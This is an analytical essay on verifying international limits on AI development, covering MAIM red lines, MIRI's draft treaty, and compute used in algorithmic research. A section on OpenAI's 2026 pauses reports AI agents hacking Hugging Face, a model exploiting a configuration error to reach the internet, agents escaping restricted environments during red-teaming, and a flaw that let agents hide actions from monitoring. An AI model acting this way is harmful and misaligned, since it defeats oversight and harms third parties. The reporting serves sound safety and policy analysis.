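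After reviewing these estimates, Anson Ho puts the yearly gain at a factor of about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and says that his answer might change from day to day. He thinks much of the gain comes from better data, which would support Arnold's decision to put data on his list. At a factor of 10, a hundredfold margin lasts two years. Across Ho's interval, it lasts between fourteen months and six and a half years, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. States therefore could not responsibly leave a threshold unchanged for five years.

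### A red line that is not a run

All this arithmetic assumes that the danger arrives with a newly trained model, but MAIM's red line is an activity, fully autonomous AI research. Inspectors who check only the size of training runs might mistake a data centre where thousands of AI systems are doing research for a busy one that serves customers and runs some small experiments. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could make rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without a large training run. To detect this, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on.

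Hendrycks and Khoja answered Arnold in September 2025. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but see these as dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also expect plenty of espionage, because intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects and most laboratories' security is too lax to keep out a well-resourced state. They think inspections could eventually supplement the spying, and that states could clarify MAIM's vague red lines through talks or, if talks failed, through early acts of sabotage.

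The fact that a race without MAIM would be just as hard to observe does not answer Arnold's objection. A government considering relying on MAIM needs to know whether its threats would work, and a state that cannot tell when its rival has crossed the line also cannot tell when to use sabotage as a warning.

The point about espionage is better, because a spy in a laboratory could read the experiment logs and learn which results had excited the researchers, which an inspector could not learn by counting chip-hours. But Hendrycks and Khoja describe lax security at laboratories that no state has yet threatened to sabotage, and those laboratories would probably tighten it if one did. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardened its projects and refused all negotiation would confirm its hostile intentions, but a government would still not know how far the rival's research had got. Arnold adds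 that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. If so, Washington would know less about Chinese research than Beijing would know about American research, and would have more reason to act on a guess.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that a red line can work only if a rival cannot take the unwanted step without crossing it and the other side can see the crossing. In MIRI's view, a line at autonomous research leaves too little distance between acceptable uses, such as AI systems that write software on their own, and a decisive advantage. Drawing the line at the abilities that make such research possible would not help much, because a model that programs better will probably also do better AI research, and developers cannot predict how good it will be. Further training or better tools can also add abilities that earlier tests did not find.

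A compute threshold is easier to define and check, but it becomes less effective as methods improve. The red lines that MIRI prefers, at chipmaking or the concentration of chips, come well before a dangerous model and should stay effective for longer. They would also weaken over time, because developers would need fewer and fewer chips.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, therefore thinks that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. He may be too pessimistic about the timing. In six months, the compute needed for a given model falls by a factor of about 1.7 if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and by nearly 8 if it improves 60-fold. Limits on compute alone would fail that soon only if methods improved very quickly or states had set the limits with little margin. Over several years, his conclusion is hard to avoid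 under any of the usual estimates of yearly improvement.

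## Proposals to inspect all computing or to restrict research itself

Restricting research is the more drastic remedy for a compute threshold that becomes less effective over time. A milder one is to count all compute, so that developers gain nothing by splitting their work into small jobs.

### Counting all the compute

Suppose that an agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and that a developer carries out a thousand runs of 10^22 FLOP in a month. Each run is a hundred times smaller than the limit, but together they use 10^25 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek's final run. A cap on total operations would add them up:

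C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ ≤ B

where each C is the compute of one job and B is the developer's budget for the month. With a budget of 10^24 FLOP, the developer could afford only a hundred of those runs. It could still afford half a million tests the size of AIMuon's first trial on GPT-2-small, so the cap would slow the scaling-up of ideas much more than the search for them.

The hard part is deciding which jobs to count. A company that serves its customers with 100,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed performs about 10^26 FLOP a month. A budget for all its computing would have to be a hundred times larger than the one in the example, and the company could use it for ten runs the size of DeepSeek's by diverting a month of computing from its customers. The budget therefore has to cover R&D compute alone, so inspectors have to distinguish research from serving customers. The best margin that Kimpson,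 Baker and Graham reported for hidden computation was about 6% of a site's capacity. At this company that comes to 6×10^24 FLOP a month, or six times the research budget. A tight cap on total operations would work for a developer with few customers, but not for a large provider unless inspectors get much better at classifying what chips do.

A cap on chips avoids this problem because nobody has to look at the jobs. A given number of chips can perform only so many operations in a month, however their owner divides up the work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes such a cap in a draft treaty. Its four main authors, including Barnett, all work at MIRI. Under the draft, any cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared site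 that inspectors monitor. A matching memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would make it harder to train one large model across many small clusters.

The authors calculate that sixteen H100s working at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. That makes a large secret run on a permitted cluster impractical, but small experiments remain practical. Even at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the sixteen chips perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year, enough for 100,000 first tests on GPT-2-small.

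The draft also treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or share a workload, but not merely because they have the same owner. This definition suits large training runs, in which the chips have to communicate constantly. Separate small experiments need no such links, so a cap meant to limit research would have to add up all the chips that one organisation owns.

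Scher and colleagues mention that the number might be lowered from sixteen to eight, but they hesitate because small clusters are hard to find. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Owners would have 120 days to register their clusters and move them to declared sites, and could then keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do.

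Two other clauses come closer to a cap on the world's total operations. The council that governs the agreement could limit how many AI chips factories make each year, so that no state can stockpile them to advance quickly after withdrawing. Its technical body could limit how fast chips run. Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying existing chips, after which a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they think monitoring can work and do not want to lose the use of existing AI models.

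### Restricting research by its subject

Inside the declared sites, the draft sets limits for each training run:

| Activity | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training between 10^22 FLOP and those limits | – | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any training | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

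The limit for further training is lower because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models are public, so governments cannot stop people from using them but could stop large modifications. The lower limit would give inspectors a better chance of detecting further training like that used to turn DeepSeek's V3 into R1.

These limits would not have restricted most of Muon's development. Everything up to the four-billion-parameter model, which took 10^21 FLOP, falls in the unrestricted band. Moonlight, at 10^23 FLOP, would have needed approval, and DeepSeek's final run would have been illegal. The draft treats a large hyperparameter search as a single training run, but a search would need about 5,000 trainings of GPT-2-small to reach 10^22 FLOP.

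For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research by its subject, regardless of how much compute it needs. Restricted research would include ways of training outside monitored sites, advances in designing or making AI chips, and better methods of training general-purpose AI if they greatly raise capabilities or reduce the compute required. It would fall into two classes. "Controlled" research could continue as long as governments monitored it and let a division of the technical body review it. "Prohibited" research would be banned everywhere, and states would have to prevent people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The draft doesn't list the topics in each class. The division would decide that, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

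Research on particular applications would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues' examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate models. Developers of self-driving vehicles or medical technology could get permission for training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The proposal is less clear about improvements made after training. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting, but the commentary includes better algorithms for running finished models in the progress that states must stop.

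A list of approved techniques connects the limits on research with the limits on training. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and they would allow only techniques on the list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of restricted research. This addresses the case of a developer who saves up secret discoveries for a run of permitted size, but it would give up much of the secrecy that a trusted cluster is supposed to protect. A developer who stayed below 10^22 FLOP would still not have to show its methods to anyone.

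Scher and colleagues think that chip controls and research restrictions would each fail alone, because AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms. If states restricted only research, developers could still apply existing methods with more compute. If *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* is right that growth in compute accounts for most of the gains at the frontier, restricting only research would leave the larger source of progress untouched.

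If states limited only chips, better algorithms would shrink the cluster that inspectors have to find. Work that needs sixteen H100s would fit on one after two and a half years if algorithms improved threefold each year, or after little more than a year at the tenfold rate that Anson Ho thinks most likely. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

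They worry even more about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. Steady progress would show governments that their limits were becoming too loose, but a jump of that size might come with little warning. A different approach to AI that never needed many chips could make the chip controls irrelevant.

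### Why lost ground is hard to recover

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. He considers continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, the same rating he gives the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Losing track of chips is "difficult" to reverse, and a state's refusal to admit inspectors is "reversible".

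Barnett does not explain the rating for algorithms at length, but the reason is fairly plain. Governments can search for missing chips, which last only a few years anyway, but they cannot make researchers forget a published method or delete every copy of the code. They can only lower the threshold and monitor smaller clusters, and each such step intrudes on more people.

A ban on research therefore protects only the margin that exists when it starts. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP based on the algorithms of mid-2025, to stay below models such as DeepSeek's V3. If methods have since improved threefold a year, a developer at the end of 2026 could match V3 with about 6×10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit. The draft allows states to lower the limit, but they would be starting from a worse position than in mid-2025.

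Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring technology, follow what AI systems can do, and talk to each other. He chose measures that cost relatively little today, and all of them would make a later agreement easier, but none would slow algorithmic research in the meantime. He also thinks nobody can tell where the point of no return lies, and that governments may recognise it only after they have passed it.

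### Objections to restricting research

The most practical objection is that nobody can predict which research will advance general capabilities. A first small test can mislead even the researchers who run it, as may have happened with the optimizer MONA. The designers of the Transformer presented it in 2017 mainly as an improvement in machine translation, so their work might well have been exempted as research on a particular application.

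Scher and colleagues rely on the research division to answer researchers' questions and redraw the boundary as evidence comes in. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could redraw it immediately for thirty days. Governments would also give researchers a secure way to report accidental discoveries. These arrangements make sense for a boundary that has to move, but they do not specify where it should be. For training runs, Scher and colleagues chose FLOP limits because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They offer no comparable measure for research, where prediction is probably even harder.

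A ban would also burden useful science and free inquiry. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and present it as an unwelcome necessity. They hope for negligible damage outside AI, partly because so few people do the relevant work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But the ban on better chips would affect far more people and products. By their count, the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, and some of the manufacturing processes for AI chips also produce chips for smartphones. It is hard to see how states could stop progress in AI chips without affecting smartphone chips.

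The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an American precedent for restricting research. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. A ban on publishing machine-learning methods would raise the same question for a field that has always published much of its work and whose leading conferences draw about 70,000 people.

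Yann LeCun rejects such restrictions outright. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive and would strengthen the dominance of the largest technology companies. The draft treaty could do so in a way that Scher and colleagues do not discuss. It would stop the largest companies from training better models but let them keep selling their existing ones, while forbidding newcomers to train a rival above 10^24 FLOP. LeCun also considered fears of human extinction premature. This is probably the main disagreement, because Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the sacrifices their plan requires, and someone who puts the chance near zero has no reason to accept them.

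Another fear is that governments would use the new powers for repression, since they would track people with certain skills and could punish them for what they studied. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They accept that officials could abuse such powers, but they think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. As safeguards, they propose multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

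The comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without an agreement. If it is decades away, the new powers are the more immediate danger. The proposed safeguards would also be weakest in the countries that most need them, since a narrow legal definition does little to protect a researcher whose government controls the courts.

States may also refuse to open their military programmes to inspectors. Barnett expects a government that bars inspectors from its military data centres to bar them from classified research too. Even if it does no such research, its rivals need to be able to confirm that. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. He thinks leaders might accept such inspections again if the alternative were a race to catastrophe. For sites that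 stay closed, he suggests using satellite images, studies of the power supply and records of chip sales.

The draft treaty makes a similar concession, with less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. It raises the concern that other states might find this unfair. A more serious weakness is that these substitutes can reveal a hidden data centre but not a small research group, which has no equivalent of the missiles that START's inspectors counted. Barnett's best answer for research is that few people can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them for secret work. That would help much less against a handful of researchers than against a large programme, and even less if AI systems did most of the work.

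### What OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work on safety grounds, and the two pauses covered very different things. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In early August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have critical abilities in cyberattack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run but continued smaller training runs and tests. OpenAI stressed in its policy newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

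The August pause therefore had much the same gap as run-level inspection. An observer who confirmed that the largest run had stopped would have learned nothing about the smaller ones. OpenAI wanted to continue those to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended, which is a good reason. But a developer could use the same exemption to look for better algorithms, and nobody could tell the difference from the size of the jobs.

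Immediately after the hack, OpenAI had used another criterion, based on what a job could do rather than how much compute it used. It stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one before letting them resume. The company also expanded its automated monitoring of what the models do, which it estimates adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also describes the new procedure, under which staff must pause a run or evaluation if they cannot establish within thirty minutes that a serious alert is false.

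The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A rule that names models covers jobs of any size that involve those models. The pause also stopped finished models from writing and running code, which they would have to do to carry out AI research. That is much closer to MAIM's red line than any limit on the size of a run. A researcher could still have tested a new optimizer on GPT-2-small, because it is far less capable than the models the pause covered.

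Both pauses have since ended. OpenAI restarted its postponed run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, with the models now cut off from the internet during training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI first had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and found no easy way for the agents to escape unseen by its monitors.

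OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "safety by press release" (quoted by tbreak). She also questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

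METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

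## How much computing power algorithmic research uses

How easily a government could hide restricted research depends partly on how much compute the research needs, and the available figures seem to conflict. Researchers developed many of the methods used in leading open models with no more hardware than one modern server holds. Yet AI companies spend several times as much on other research and development as on training the models they release.

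### What single innovations used

Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. He selected them because the developers had used them, rather than because other researchers often cited them. For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train every model for the original paper and added up the estimates. He also noted the capacity of the hardware where the paper reported it.

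The totals are small next to a frontier run. The largest, for multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens ahead at once), is 3.85×10^23 FLOP. All 36 together come to about 1.5×10^24 FLOP, less than half of the estimated 3.8×10^24 for a later version of V3. Barnett's main question is how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on total operations. His catalogue gives these counts:

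| Cap on total operations | Innovations under the cap, out of 36 | Time for eight H100s at 40% of peak to use it up |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 3.6 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 5 weeks |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 1 year |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 10 years |

Training OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, took on the order of 10^21 FLOP. Barnett concludes that even a cap at that level would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and that compute caps alone are therefore unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

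Nine innovations account for much of this result, because they needed almost no operations. Most of the nine make existing calculations run faster, or spread them over more chips, without changing the answer. Researchers can test such a method in a few training steps, without training a whole model to see whether it learns as well. Only a third of the other 27 innovations needed less than 10^21 FLOP.

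Counting innovations also gives each one the same weight. The Transformer, which was unusually valuable, took so little compute to develop that it fits under every cap in the table. If the most valuable ideas often take that little compute, a cap that stops half of the innovations would stop much less than half of the progress. Barnett leaves for future work a comparison of the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain.

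Barnett's conclusion is weaker for recent work. Eight of the innovations date from 2024, and seven of those took at least 6.6×10^22 FLOP. Under one cap he describes, 10^21 FLOP a month, the experiments behind the median 2024 innovation would have taken ten years. Researchers would surely have found ways to test their ideas with less compute, but the cap would almost certainly still have slowed them.

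Barnett's similar result for a hardware cap of eight H100s is based on fewer cases, because only 23 of the 36 innovations have a hardware figure, and none of the eight from 2024 do. The seven larger projects of 2024 would each have taken between eight months and nearly four years on eight H100s running at 40% of their peak.

Eight H100s is half of the sixteen that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone run without monitoring. Of the 23 innovations with a hardware figure, sixteen would fit within that limit. The other seven are all ways to train efficiently across many chips. The most demanding, PTD-P, combines several ways of dividing up the work and used hardware equal to about 480 H100s. A researcher limited to sixteen chips has little need for such methods, so the draft's limit would mostly block research that helps people with large clusters.

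These requirements have been rising. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, Barnett finds that operations per innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) and hardware capacity by a factor of 2.1 (1.4 to 2.8). If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow research, although they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

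The trend may reflect the hardware researchers had more than the compute they needed. Cheaper chips explain only part of the increase, because the compute that a dollar buys grew by only about 1.3 times a year. But projects with more hardware also tended to use more operations, and researchers with a large cluster may run large experiments simply because they can. At least six of the eight innovations from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek, which had more chips than a university and good reason to test an idea thoroughly before building a model on it. The projection for 2028 is therefore a reasonable guess at how much compute well-supplied laboratories will use, but a poor guide to how much a laboratory trying to stay small would need.

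### What whole programmes spend

The best evidence on total spending comes from stock-market filings. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on compute for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those sums with the cost of training the models that each company released, and compares the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

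| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The filings give only the total. To estimate the share of final runs, Denain and Wu took the FLOP behind each released model, including its later training, and converted them into money:

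cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, would cost about $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3.00. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from such ranges, each time applying the same utilisation and price to every model. This is cautious, because errors that differed between models would partly cancel out and make the result look more certain than it is.

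Reinforcement learning adds further uncertainty because much of the work is generating answers, which keeps the chips less busy. The article gives their utilisation as 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. At the lower figures, the same training takes more chip time, which would raise the share of computing power used by final runs.

The estimate for MiniMax is the most uncertain, because of a single video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, or 4% to 36% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs falls to about 12% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%). That is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The 12.3% share for Z.ai may instead be too high, because the company's disclosed figure covers compute from outside suppliers but omits its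 own hardware.

The OpenAI figure comes from financial documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024 and reporters later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in all. If it were three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would make up 8% of it. Most of the uncertainty is about GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At the price range that Denain and Wu also used, that would cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute, so final runs were almost certainly a minority of it.

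OpenAI spent the other 90% on generating synthetic training data and training models it never released, as well as on small experiments. A large run counts as "other" in this accounting if its model was never released, even though an inspector of large runs would see it. No one outside the companies knows how the 90% is divided among these uses.

Money also differs from operations. Chips stand idle while researchers wait for results, restart failed jobs and look for bugs, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep them busy. If s is the share of spending that goes to final runs, and r is the utilisation of all other R&D work divided by that of final runs, then

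share of final runs in FLOP = s ÷ (s + r(1 − s))

For OpenAI, s is about 0.1. If other work uses the chips half as efficiently as final runs do, final runs account for 18% of the operations. If it uses them a quarter as efficiently, they account for 31%. The same assumptions give 37% and 54% for MiniMax, so final runs might have accounted for most of the operations there. However, spending is the more useful measure for inspectors who account for chip-hours, because a chip reserved for experiments takes up space and appears in the books whether or not it is busy.

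Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this, or 66%, went to training, research and running Claude internally. The corresponding figure a year earlier was $1.2 billion. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not separate experiments from final runs. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts its spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone. OpenAI, whose breakdown of compute is the best known, has postponed its own listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so a comparable filing from it may be some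 way off.

### How small experiments add up

Assuming 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the published experiments behind all 36 of Barnett's innovations would cost a little over $3 million. MiniMax, a small developer, spent about $109 million in a single year on R&D compute other than final runs, more than thirty times as much.

DeepSeek itself invented five of the innovations in V3, which allows a second comparison. The published experiments for those five took about 5.4×10^23 FLOP, a seventh of the estimate for V3. If final runs made up between a tenth and a quarter of DeepSeek's R&D compute, as they did of spending at the other three companies, the published experiments were 1 to 4% of its programme. This estimate is crude, because it treats V3 as DeepSeek's only final run and shares of spending as shares of compute. But better data would have to change the numbers a great deal to close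 the gap between the published experiments and the whole programme.

Much of the difference comes from failed ideas and large-scale validation, which Barnett's figures leave out. Developers spend computing power on this validation, whether or not all of it is necessary.

A made-up example shows how much both can add to the total. Suppose that testing an idea takes 10^21 FLOP, that one idea in fifty succeeds, and that validating each success takes a further 10^23 FLOP. Then

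compute per adopted innovation = 50 × 10^21 + 10^23 = 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

A developer that wants twenty such innovations for its next model would use 3×10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as the estimate for V3. Almost all the jobs would be tests that one eight-chip machine could finish in under four days, and none would exceed 10^23 FLOP. An inspector who looked only for runs above 10^24 FLOP would find none of them, although the programme as a whole would use three times that amount.

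Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to R&D. That would be more than 800,000 H100-equivalents, or over 100,000 times the eight H100s in Barnett's hardware cap. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for all purposes, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1 million. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute. A government trying to conceal a programme of that size would have to explain why a noticeable share of the world's AI chips was missing.

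Less wealthy developers also need far more than a few machines. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, the R&D budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai would each pay for between 5,000 and 16,000 chips running all year. Even 5,000 chips is more than 300 times the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. But that number is below or near the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find, and MiniMax rents all its R&D compute from cloud providers, whose buildings serve many customers. Inspectors would be much more likely to notice such a programme in records of chips and cloud contracts than in satellite images.

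Inspectors could therefore miss every individual run in a programme but still notice its total use of computing power, if they could count all the chips and tell what they were for. A secret state programme would have no public customers whose use could hide its own, unless it shared chips with a commercial service.

### How small a competitive programme could be

None of these figures shows the minimum needed for algorithmic research, because Barnett and Epoch AI both measured what developers used when they could get a lot of compute. A developer trying to avoid inspectors would behave differently. Barnett expects that researchers under a strict cap would test ideas on smaller models and stop unpromising experiments sooner, so the same discoveries might have required even less compute than his low totals.

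MiniMax and Z.ai provide a partial test of whether developers with small budgets give up experiments, because each had only about 3 to 4% of OpenAI's R&D budget. Both still spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they could learn from the leaders, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Copying does help. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But people who know that something is possible still have to work out how to do it, which seems to take a good deal of trial and error.

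Followers would be expected to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders' mistakes. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which might have saved it some research. Because the data cover only three companies and the error bars are wide, they rightly draw no firm conclusion.

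The test is also incomplete because both companies were catching up. Their budgets show roughly what it costs to stay some distance behind the frontier while others publish papers and sell access to better models. A state cheating on an agreement that stopped frontier development everywhere would have less to copy. It might need a larger programme than MiniMax's to make progress, or a smaller one if it accepted slower progress.

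Gaps in Barnett's catalogue add to the uncertainty. He studied open models, so he could not include what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discovered and kept secret. These innovations may have taken more compute, since these companies have the most, but some of their best ideas may have needed little. He also left out innovations in post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. In the past, post-training used far less compute than pre-training, so experiments on it may have used less too. Outsiders know little about how much compute post-training takes. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's early reasoning models ranges from 1 to 30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on.

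Barnett infers from his results that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because they already have enough hardware for the kind of research he catalogued. This seems right for discovering individual methods, but it is less convincing for finding out which methods work together in a large model, which is probably where much of the money goes. *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues the opposite, that developers with more compute also innovate faster because they have enough of it to test whether ideas scale. Its examples are Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, all from OpenAI or Google. Those companies also had many of the best-paid researchers, so their record doesn't show how much of their success came from chips and how much from talent.

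Better data would narrow the range considerably. The most useful would be a complete log of one development programme, with the size, purpose and result of every job from the first test to the released model. Analysts could use it to calculate how many ideas fail for each one that succeeds, and how much compute goes to validation, synthetic data and unreleased models. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers about the ratio between the compute they report and the compute they use. That would be quicker, but researchers probably wouldn't remember their failed experiments exactly.

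Some developers could already report part of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things that the company thinks the public should be able to track. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. About 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work during one week in July 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A company that can calculate that share could presumably also separate the compute used for experiments from that used for final training runs.

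Even a perfect log would record only how much compute a programme used when it had plenty of chips, not the minimum it needed. To find that minimum, someone would have to limit compute deliberately. For example, they could give teams of equal skill budgets of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP to improve the same training method, then test the results in equally large runs. If the teams with the smallest budgets did nearly as well as the others, limits on compute would offer little protection against secret research. Each of the several validation runs at the end would take about 10^23 FLOP and cost a few hundred thousand dollars, a small fraction of what any of these companies spends on research in a week.

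## Whether results from small models hold for large ones

An experiment of that kind would show how good the discoveries made on small budgets are. Researchers have already studied the narrower question of whether a gain measured on a small model holds on a large one. Much of the dispute over inspection depends on the answer. If researchers must confirm every idea at scale, a hidden programme will eventually have to run a large experiment, which inspectors can watch for. If small models are enough, the programme could go undetected until its final training run.

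### Gains that grow with compute

The best evidence that scale matters comes from an attempt to explain past gains in training efficiency. The 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible by testing changes on small models. Together, those changes made training only 7.9 times more efficient. They then added published estimates for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. This raised the total to only about 76 times, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

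They suspected that some improvements are worth much more in large runs than in small ones. To check, they trained LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time), Transformers with early components and Transformers with modern components, each in a range of sizes. For each family they fitted the usual scaling law, L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), with the floor E set at 1.9. The exponent α, which measures how fast extra compute reduces the loss, was 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the early Transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones.

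A small difference in exponents matters a great deal over a long range. Suppose that somebody trains a modern Transformer with compute C, and that an LSTM has to reach the same loss. Setting the two formulas equal shows how many times more compute the LSTM needs:

gain(C) = (A_LSTM ÷ A_T)^(1/α_LSTM) × C^(α_T/α_LSTM − 1)

where T stands for the Transformer. If the exponents were equal, C would drop out and the gain would be the same at every size. With the fitted values (39.7 and 86.2 for the two A's), C has an exponent of about 0.39, so each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by six:

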